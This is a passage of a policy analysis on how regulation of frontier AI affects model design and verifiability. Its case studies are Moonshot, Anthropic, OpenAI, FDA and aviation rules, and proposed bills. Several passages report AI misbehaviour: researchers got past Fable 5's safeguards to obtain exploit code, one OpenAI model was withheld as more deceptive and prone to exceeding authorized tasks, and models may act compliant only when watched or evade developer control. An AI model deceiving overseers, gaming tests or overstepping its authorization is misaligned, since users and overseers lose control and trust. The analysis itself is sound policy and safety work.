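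The order states that it does not authorize any licensing requirement. But ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action made the voluntary framework compulsory in practice, because other developers could see what might happen if they refused. The think tank often opposes the administration, but it acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

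The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the models it covers among the things that outsiders still don't know. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, described the approval system as "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Developers therefore know that the government cares about hacking, but not how much hacking ability is too much. They can plan a release with that information, but it gives them little guidance for designing a model.

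In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. A month is a long time for developers that release models in quick succession. Anthropic, for example, went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months.

### Do developers stay below the European threshold?

The European threshold is public and numerical, so it allows a better test. The AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ operations of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If developers were avoiding the threshold, models should cluster just below it.

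Epoch AI, a research group, counts 33 publicly disclosed models released through mid-2025 that probably used at least 10²⁵ operations. It gives numerical estimates for 25 of them, and six of those lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵. If developers had been avoiding the 10²⁵ threshold, there should be a gap in that range. One of the six is Mistral Large, whose French developer could hardly expect to escape European law.

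This is weak evidence against avoidance. Inflection-2, another of the six, came out before European negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and some of the other developers may have had no plans to sell in Europe. A proper test would also need an accurate count of the models just below the line. Epoch names another 22 models that it thinks are below the line, but it can't confidently rule out that they are above it, so the true number above the line could be from 33 to 55.

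Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch sometimes estimates it from a model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one version of the Chinese model Qwen-2.5, which put the model above the threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it. This method couldn't detect a developer that stopped 10% short of the threshold.

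Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much computing power developers would have and how they would divide it among models of different sizes. They expect 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% chance that the number falls between 103 and 306. They also forecast 81 models above 10²⁶.

Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data from 2017 to 2023, before the Act's duties applied, so their forecast is a rough estimate of how many models would exceed the threshold if no developer tried to avoid it. They warn that the forecast could be too high if the rules make developers less willing to release such models. But the forecast's range is so wide that only a very large shortfall would be noticeable, and a slump in AI investment could also cause one.

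The best reason to doubt that leading developers avoid the threshold is that they would fall far behind their rivals in compute. The largest training runs have been growing about 4.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). At that rate, a company that kept its training runs at the threshold would be using about a tenth as much compute as its rivals after 18 months. A leading developer is unlikely to accept that disadvantage to avoid some testing and reporting. By early 2025, xAI had already trained Grok-3 with an estimated 46 times the threshold amount.

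Smaller developers are more likely to respond to the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A model at the threshold might therefore cost about $10 million, and a compliance team would add noticeably to that. Rogers likewise found that inexperienced firms responded most to changes in medical device rules. Companies making their first model of this size would probably be the first to avoid the threshold, if any do.

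Even if a developer kept a model below a training-compute threshold to avoid regulation, the model would not necessarily be narrower or weaker. As *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues, training compute is an imperfect measure of capability, and a model below the threshold can still be general-purpose.

### Moonshot takes out hacking data

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, made the clearest recent change to a model's underlying capability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported in October that the company had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and cybersecurity tasks from its reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces whatever works.

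Moonshot tested how well K3.1 Pro could find and exploit flaws in software. The model scored 81%, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), while a version trained without these precautions scored 90.5%. The released model therefore failed about twice as often as the other version. But its predecessor had scored only 33%, a figure that Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) also reports. Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because much of what makes a model good at programming also makes it good at hacking.

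Moonshot's stated reason was that it didn't want to publish a model that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. It was about to release the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it. Once a company publishes weights, it can't take them back, or block a user or add a safeguard as it could if they were private. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Leaving a skill undeveloped is one of the few protections that might last after an open model is released.

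A week before the announcement, China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting the export of tools that find software flaws automatically. A week is too short to filter the data and retrain the model, so Moonshot can't have been reacting to the published proposal, though it may have heard about the plan earlier.

Reputation is harder to rule out as a motive. A White House adviser had recently accused Moonshot of training its previous model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and releasing the world's best hacking model to everyone would have given American officials another reason to act against the company. Concern about misuse still explains the decision best, because it accounts for why Moonshot changed the training itself and did so before publishing the weights. Liability is the least convincing explanation, since a company in Beijing would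 be difficult to sue over a stranger's attack in another country.

Moonshot measured all of this itself. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody else could check the figures until the weights were available. Outsiders can now test the released model but not the more capable version that Moonshot held back, so they still can't verify the size of the reduction.

K3.1 Pro also remains a very general system. Maier reports that Moonshot trained it on hundreds of types of task at once. Moonshot weakened one skill within that system. We would expect this kind of change from a rule about dangerous abilities, but such a rule probably wasn't the main cause here.

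### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic kept its model's hacking ability and restricted who could use it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Harrison.ai similarly had one broad X-ray system and a restricted version for some customers.

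The arrangement began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. When users asked Fable 5 about certain subjects, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic said it did this because misuse could cause serious damage, and that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The timing supports that explanation. Anthropic had limited an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to a small group since early April (DeepLearning.AI, *Behold Mythos!*, 2026), two months before the executive order. The Center for American Progress traces the order to Anthropic's announcement of what Mythos could do, so the company's restriction helped bring about the rule. Something similar may have happened with self-driving cars, when regulators settled on the speed that Audi had already chosen.

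Expected regulation could still have made the safeguards stricter. Since April, Anthropic had been working with the government on the approach behind the order. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards and made the safeguards strict enough to block many more harmless requests than in any earlier release. A company would take these steps if it expected officials to examine its model, but also if it was worried about hackers.

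Despite the precautions, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic on June 12 from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Kahn (2026) reports that the ban included those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new filter that stops the researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned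 the next day after 19 days offline.

Safety concern best explains why there are two versions. Government pressure best explains the new filter, but the company added it to comply after the fact. Other developers may start to anticipate such pressure, because they have now seen that one reported weakness can take a company's best model off the market for nearly three weeks. They may now consider blocking too many requests the smaller risk, even though it annoys customers.

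The episode also led Anthropic to promise that government partners could test its most advanced models and their safeguards before broad release, when a model substantially extends abilities relevant to national security. Anthropic also called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Its motives may be mixed, since a company that already accepts such testing would gain if its competitors had to accept it too.

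### OpenAI's delayed releases

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is the easiest of these decisions to explain, because the government requested it. The company had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26, but instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to Stratfor, OpenAI made clear that it didn't want such government vetting to become normal practice in the long run. The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

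Two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI changed its plan because the government asked it to. Regulation explains this better than safety concern, reputation or liability, if we count an informal request as regulation. For 12 days, the request changed who could use the model. There is no sign that it changed what the model could do, and it came too late to affect the training.

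Axios reported in June that other leading developers were working out how to comply with the order, and that uncertainty was a central concern for the industry. If this process becomes routine, developers may make such changes before anyone asks. They would then set aside a month for government access, as medical device companies set aside months for FDA review.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, for a different reason. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

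Safety concerns are the best explanation for this decision, though they overlap with commercial interest. Corporate customers let these models work on their computer systems, and a model that goes beyond its instructions could delete a customer's files or leak its data. OpenAI could then lose customers or face lawsuits, so reputation and liability were also reasons for the decision.

Regulation may also have played a part. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalizes them for failing to follow it. This can give a company's own standards some legal force and make it riskier to release a model that doesn't meet them. If the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed were part of the published framework, the safety team had at least one more argument for waiting.

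OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision set the company back about a month and meant giving up one version of its model, but the replacement was just as general.

### Why AI is best at tasks with checkable answers

The effects of regulation on frontier AI are hard to identify, mainly because developers have their own reasons to prefer tasks with checkable answers. Models have improved fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right. The way developers train models is enough to explain this pattern, so it need not be a sign that they expected regulators to favor checkable AI.

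Suppose a developer gives a model a programming problem and has it make 16 attempts. A program tests each attempt, and four attempts pass. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. One common training method subtracts that average from each attempt's reward, so the successful attempts score +0.75 and the failures −0.25. It then adjusts the model to make the approaches behind the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the developer needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

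A developer can train a model on 160,000 attempts at 10,000 problems without anyone reading an answer. If the task were instead to write a business plan, and an expert needed half an hour to judge each attempt, judging the same number would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. Developers can use another AI model as the judge, but it makes mistakes, and training can teach a model to exploit them.

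Tasks whose answers are easy to check reliably are attractive for both training and regulatory testing. Developers might favor these tasks because they are easier to train on or because they anticipate regulation, and either motive would lead to more progress in programming than in business planning.

Recent models fit this pattern. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. But *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities, none met the standard it expects of employees. Real work also differs from test problems in other ways, such as how much a worker has to know about the organization, so checkability may explain only part of the gap.

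Three facts suggest that training methods are the main reason developers concentrate on mathematics and programming. No regulator reviews a model's mathematics or ordinary programming before release, so concentrating on them doesn't make approval easier. Moonshot works under a different legal system from American companies but promotes its coding results in much the same way. Developers also use these training methods to build general models, whereas a company trying to satisfy a cautious reviewer would have reason to offer a model that only writes code.

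Checking a model's answer to one task also does not verify how the system behaves on others. A mathematician can confirm that a model's proof is correct without learning whether the same model would help with a cyberattack or stay within its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on that kind of behavior.

Moonshot's decision is more informative than the others because ease of training doesn't explain it. Hacking is easy to check, since an attack on a test system either works or doesn't, so a developer following the easiest rewards would have trained its model to hack. Moonshot instead accepted a lower test score than its usual methods could have achieved.

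The executive order may allow a cleaner comparison. Ordinary programming and hacking are both easy to check, but only hacking ability brings a model under the order. If models released after June 2026 kept improving at programming while their hacking skills leveled off, training methods could not explain the difference. Concern about misuse could still explain it, because that concern is also about hacking, so researchers would need to know whether the leveling off began before the order. They would also need to test the models without their safeguards, because a filter like Fable's can make a model look less capable than it is.

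## Whether regulation could steer frontier AI toward verifiable systems

The rules that frontier developers faced by late 2026 have mostly affected a few dangerous capabilities and who can use them. They give developers little reason to build models whose important properties an outsider can check. A government that wanted such models could make uncontrollable systems more expensive to build, withhold permission until a developer proves its system safe, or test general systems for competence, as examiners test doctors. Each approach would reward different designs, and not always verifiable ones.

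### Making autonomous general systems cost more

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, sorts AI by how autonomous, general and capable it is. He would stop developers from combining high levels of all three. They could still build "Tool AI", which lacks a high level of at least one and stays under human control. Tool AI can be narrow, like the Go program AlphaGo, or very general, like a system that answers hard questions on any subject but takes no action.

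In the same work, Aguirre also proposes hard caps on computing power of 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run one. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed would reach the second cap. Inspectors could check such caps fairly easily, because it is difficult to hide that many chips or the power they use. But a model under the cap might be just as opaque as one above it. The training cap would affect leading developers immediately, since xAI used nearly half that amount on Grok-3 in early 2025.

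Aguirre's other main instrument is strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful. Ordinary negligence law requires the injured person to show that the developer was careless. Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability, and would be more lenient toward systems that clearly lack one of the three.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an autonomous assistant would earn a company $60 million a year more than a supervised version that waits for a person's approval, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected cost of the harm is $100 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would sell the supervised version. A company with only $20 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is $20 million a year and it would sell the autonomous version.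 Gans's preference for liability over bans is weakest in cases like this. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers have little data for setting the price.

Lighter treatment for supervised systems could also encourage supervision in name only. Carmakers could offer a much broader system at Level 2 than at Level 3 because the driver stayed responsible at Level 2. An AI developer could add an approval button that users press without reading what they are approving. Aguirre wants people to be "deeply and centrally involved" in what the system does, and a regulator would need a way to measure that. It could plant 100 errors in the actions an AI proposes and count how many the users catch. If they caught only ten, the regulator should treat the system as autonomous.

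Some legislators would go further than a surcharge. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a September bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A ban would strongly discourage developers from building superintelligence, but it wouldn't give them a reason to make less capable systems easier to check.

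### Proof before permission

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers be required to show that their systems are safe, so that regulators wouldn't have to show that the systems are dangerous. A regulator would list categories of risk and set an acceptable probability for each. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

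Regulation that steers frontier AI toward verifiable systems would be modeled on nuclear power. American reactor designers have to show that their designs would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators, but nobody has comparable records for the parts of a frontier model. Testing the whole model doesn't solve the problem. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, a tester needs about 300,000 realistic uses without a failure, and no such test exists for a global disaster.

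Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for evidence about a model's internal workings and training as well as its behavior. For example, developers could show that they understand a system by predicting what it will do in new situations. The regulator would also look at the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

A stricter proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They would give each system a quantitative guarantee with three components:

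- The safety specification states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
- The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Outsiders can audit the result.

Suppose an AI controls the heater in a chemical tank. The specification is that the temperature must never exceed 100 degrees. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees in a minute with the heater on and doesn't rise with it off. A simple program reads the temperature at the start of each minute and keeps the heater off for that minute if the reading is 97 or more. Otherwise, the AI decides whether the heater is on.

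The proof has two steps. If the temperature is below 97 degrees at the start of a minute, it is below 99 at the end. If it is 97 or more at the start, the heater is off and the temperature doesn't rise. A tank that starts cold therefore never reaches 99 degrees. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI makes its decisions, so it holds even if the AI is an enormous neural network that nobody understands.

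The world model could still be wrong, perhaps because a switch sticks. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the chance of an error in the world model is at most 1 in 100,000 each minute, the specification will hold for an hour with at least 99.94% probability. For a full year, the guaranteed probability falls to about 0.5%. The tank may well be fine all year, but the proof no longer gives much reason to think so. A 99% guarantee for the year would require the chance of error to be below about 1 in 50 million each minute.

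A chatbot is much harder to verify this way. "Never give harmful advice" has no agreed mathematical definition, and predicting whether advice will hurt someone requires a model of that person and much of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. That last argument is less convincing, because a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do, while a dangerous AI needs to find only one plan that works.

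### Examining AI somewhat like a doctor

If a developer has to supply separate proof for each function, affirmative safety could favor narrow products for the same reason that medical device review does. Gottlieb (2025), in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, writes that many makers of electronic medical record software deliberately left out analytical features that would have brought the software under FDA review. Gottlieb gives no figures or company names, but led the FDA from 2017 to 2019 and was well placed to hear about such decisions.

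In August 2026 the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* raised a possible alternative for such devices. The paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas. The FDA usually tests software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but with generative AI the range may be "too large for such testing to be practical", according to a passage quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026).

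The FDA is therefore considering a competence test inspired by how doctors qualify. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a two-part test that includes benchmarking. In benchmarking, the developer tests the product's clinical knowledge, analysis, communication and safety behavior, and how well its abilities generalize. If the product acts as an agent, the developer also tests whether it can safely plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

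The other part, clinical confirmation, could use past patients' data, a prospective study, or "shadow deployment", in which the product runs in a working clinic without affecting anyone's care. The FDA would ask for more evidence on products that act more independently or could do more harm when wrong.

Testing software on a random sample of ordinary cases could greatly reduce developers' incentive to keep it narrow. Testing Harrison.ai's 124 findings one by one would take something like 80,000 X-rays. Suppose an examiner instead drew 3,000 scans at random from ordinary practice, and the software made a serious error on 5% of them. The true error rate would probably be within 0.8 percentage points of that, whether the software covered four findings or 124. Adding a finding would therefore raise the cost of the evidence much less than if each finding were tested separately.

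But the examiner would learn little about rare conditions, because a condition present in one scan in 1,000 would appear only about three times. Medical examiners also test only a sample of what doctors need to know, and they can assume that someone who answers those questions well has learned much of the rest. That assumption is riskier with AI, which can do very well at one task and badly at a similar one. The examiner would have to add cases of the most important rare conditions, so a broad system would still need some additional testing.

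Setting the pass mark is also difficult. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports that the FDA suggests comparing a product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. About half of clinicians would fall short of the median standard. A lower standard might still help patients who would otherwise see nobody, but could harm those who would otherwise see a specialist.

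The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. That would most help developers of general products, who can't test every use in advance. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also thinks competency testing is essentially a new name for the verification and validation that device makers already do. If so, developers of broad products may save less than they would expect from the new name.

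The FDA would test the finished device as patients or doctors would use it, not just the foundation model. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* expects the agency to look at what a product does instead of how its maker labels it, which would make careful wording less useful to developers. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't settled which generative functions count as devices, and that formal guidance could be years away. A general chatbot whose maker avoids medical claims might therefore keep its easier regulatory path.

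### Approval for frontier models

Competency tests could also become part of an approval system for frontier models. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 report by Cole Salvador, proposes requiring approval for only the largest AI projects, before a large training run and again before deployment. The first approval decision could influence the design while it is still easy to change, but the regulator would have no finished model to test. Two of the main difficulties, according to Salvador, are getting reliable experiments and deciding what makes a model ready for deployment.

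In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that simply copying drug approval would work for AI. A drug is a fixed substance, whereas an AI model changes with its updates, instructions and tools, and several companies may contribute to the final product. Regulators also can't put reliable probabilities on harms that nobody has seen. Carpenter and Ezell think governments could overcome some of these problems by learning from other AI rules and improving their tests. Carpenter's caution is notable because his earlier model shows how approval can increase the use of a product.

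Politicians have changed their minds about government approval of AI models more than once. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing during an earlier push for regulation, and describes a later consensus around published safety frameworks. By December 2026, members of Congress were again proposing to let the government block a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department.

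| Bill | Who would test models | Standard or approval required |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, before internal or external deployment |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

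A developer could satisfy any of these bills with an opaque model if the evaluators only had to look for dangerous behavior and find none. This resembles the case in the small model of breadth where one failure can block a product. We would expect developers to weaken or restrict the skills most likely to fail, as Moonshot did with hacking, and keep the rest of the model general.

The SAFE AI Act could affect development more directly. It would let the regulator require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities or the inputs to development, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican backer, wants companies to be able to "show they've done their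 homework", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure and penalties. The July version sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). A violation that lasted a year could therefore bring a fine of $365 million, far more than the fine for a first violation of New York's law.

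The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a legal power to block models would mean little without people able to test them. If approval depended on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates models, CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute thinks that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

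Developers also try to influence the rules they expect. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, and Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. If companies expect to win a weaker rule, they have less reason to redesign their systems.

### Neural networks in aircraft

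In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its guidance for developers who want approval for machine learning. The agency did not yet have detailed binding rules on the subject, but the guidance let companies design products with its expectations in mind.

A developer starts by defining the conditions in which its system will operate. For a camera that helps pilots find the runway, these would include altitude, weather, light and runway type. The developer then shows that its data cover those conditions, that the trained network performs well in them, and that the version installed on the aircraft still behaves as intended. The system also has to detect when it has left those conditions, so that the pilot can take over.

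The 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them, but not the most autonomous systems or any model that keeps learning in service. A developer who wants the clearest path to approval therefore has a reason to freeze the model, state its limits and keep a person involved.

Testing alone would not be enough for the most critical functions. On large airliners, a catastrophic failure must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or a century of flying for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Aircraft designers instead add backups and simpler systems that can catch errors, then calculate how likely all of the systems are to fail together.

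Aviation's approach could work for a frontier model that does one job, such as reading maintenance records, but not for the whole model, because nobody can collect data that cover every question a user might ask. Aviation is therefore a better precedent for steering how companies use general models than for steering which ones they build.

### Tests that developers learn to pass

A developer that knows the test may improve its score without making the product safer. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. An AI company could do something similar without intending to, by training its model on tasks that resemble the evaluation. To limit this, regulators can keep their tests secret and change them often. The FDA is also considering whether independent organizations could maintain the test data, which would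 make it harder for developers to train on it.

Secrecy helps less if the model can recognize a test. Wasil and colleagues describe two models that respond identically to a set of inputs, although one follows instructions and the other follows them only when it thinks someone is watching. Wasil and colleagues propose testing the tools that examine models' internal workings. For example, investigators could be given 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and have to find the deceptive ones without relying on any difference in behavior.

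Such tools matter because some laws now depend on claims that behavioral tests can't support. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. If a company runs a million test conversations and finds no attempt to do this, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, or up to 3,000 attempts a day for a service with a billion daily conversations. Even that limit assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

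A regulator could ask for claims that are easier to support. For example, an inspector can check that an agent has no access to a company's payment system, whatever the agent's motives are.

Formal proofs have a different weakness, because they cover only what the specification includes. The proof about the heater doesn't rule out the AI ruining the chemicals by leaving them too cold. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications and allowing for uncertainty about which is right. That would help with omissions people can anticipate, but for a general assistant, the most serious omissions may be the ones nobody thought of.

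### Familiar designs, foreign rivals and lost benefits

Approval standards can also favor whatever design the regulator already understands. Critics of American nuclear licensing argue that rules written for reactors cooled by ordinary water made other designs slower and more expensive to license. In December 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission permitted construction of Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt. It was the first reactor without water cooling to get such a permit in more than 50 years. The permit shows that other designs can be approved. The long gap fits the critics' account, but high costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged companies from building reactors of any kind.

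An AI standard could do the same if it required evaluators to read a model's written reasoning. That would favor models that reason in words, even if another design turned out to be easier to verify. Andrew Freedman, who runs a group that supports independent verifiers, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that freezing rules in place won't work. Freedman would have verifiers compete and answer for real-world outcomes. However, if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient. A safer way to avoid locking in a design is to state the result a developer must demonstrate and accept several kinds of evidence for it.

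Foreign developers may also ignore an American rule. Moonshot, a Beijing company, publishes its model weights, so people could download an unverified model even if American companies had stopped making them. A government can partly address this by regulating use. A rule that hospitals and power companies may use only AI with verified limits on what it can do would apply equally to foreign and American models. It wouldn't stop a criminal from running a downloaded model at home. The main options for that risk are agreements between governments and controls on chips.

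The last objection is that steering could sacrifice useful products. General systems may sometimes be safer than several narrow ones. Aidoc's foundation model produced about a tenth as many false alerts as the company's older single-condition tools. Doctors can also get less from a capable system when it is separate from their normal work. Gottlieb describes a study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better than the participating physicians, yet giving physicians access to it did not significantly improve their clinical decisions. One suggested reason was that it was separate from the medical record.

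Aguirre thinks we would lose "surprisingly little" by building only Tool AI, and could enjoy any great benefits of more powerful AI once it is safe to build. Aguirre acknowledges that cures would take longer, but this delay matters more than the argument suggests, because roughly 60 million people die each year and those who die before the cures arrive can't benefit from them. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that. The objection about delay is much weaker against rules that reward verifiability in general systems, because those rules don't require developers to build narrower ones.

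### Cheaper proofs

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Researchers spent about 20 person-years verifying the roughly 9,000 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. AI has made proofs much easier to write, as Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows. A small checking program can confirm each step, so the reader doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

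People still have to decide what to prove. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, it might prove something true but useless, so a person should read the specification carefully. Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most when the specification is short and precise. Good candidates include encryption software, programs that control an agent's permissions, and machines with well-understood physics.

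Large neural networks are much harder to verify. Researchers can sometimes prove that small changes to an input won't change a network's output, but this doesn't prove the output is right. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees of safety properties for frontier systems. Better theorem-proving also doesn't provide a mathematical definition of "harmful advice".

A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by putting a general model inside a small verified program. In Utah's acne pilot, for example, an AI could help write a program that blocks unlisted drugs and a proof that the program does so. Officials could read the one-sentence specification. The proof wouldn't show that the system chooses the right drug from the list.

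As proofs become easier to produce, developers have less reason to make the model itself narrow for the sake of verifiability. Aguirre similarly suggests combining AI with ordinary software so that people can monitor the whole system. Developers might then put very general models inside products with narrow, well-verified permissions.

### When steering could work

To steer developers toward verifiable systems, regulation would need to reward verifiability itself. If a rule rewards a short list of functions or an approval button, developers will supply just that. A regulator that wants verified limits on what agents can do could offer faster review or lower liability for agents that have them. It would have to check the limits on the finished product, since a developer could otherwise verify one version and sell another.

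Developers would also need to know the standard before they train the model. European aviation companies can read what the regulator expects, whereas frontier developers in the US face a classified test of hacking ability. Regulators can publish the property they are testing for and the pass mark while keeping individual test questions secret. Developers should also be able to remove or restrict a function that fails without losing approval for the rest. Otherwise, a narrow product may again be the safest commercial choice.

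The regulator needs enough skilled staff to find a bad product and enough independence to reject it. It also has to revise the standard when a better design or test appears, and its rule has to cover competitors who could otherwise win the same customers with a cheaper, unverified product.

These conditions are easiest to meet in medicine, aviation and other areas where a regulator already decides what customers may use and the operator can state what would count as a failure. They are hardest to meet for a general model's underlying capabilities. Compute caps or limits on capability growth could slow the development of those capabilities, but wouldn't necessarily make the models more verifiable.

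Hashim and colleagues criticize the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait before most of its measures would take effect, since the risks could grow a great deal in that time. The Commerce Department could publish draft standards in the first few months of the wait, while developers are still deciding how to build the models those standards would cover.
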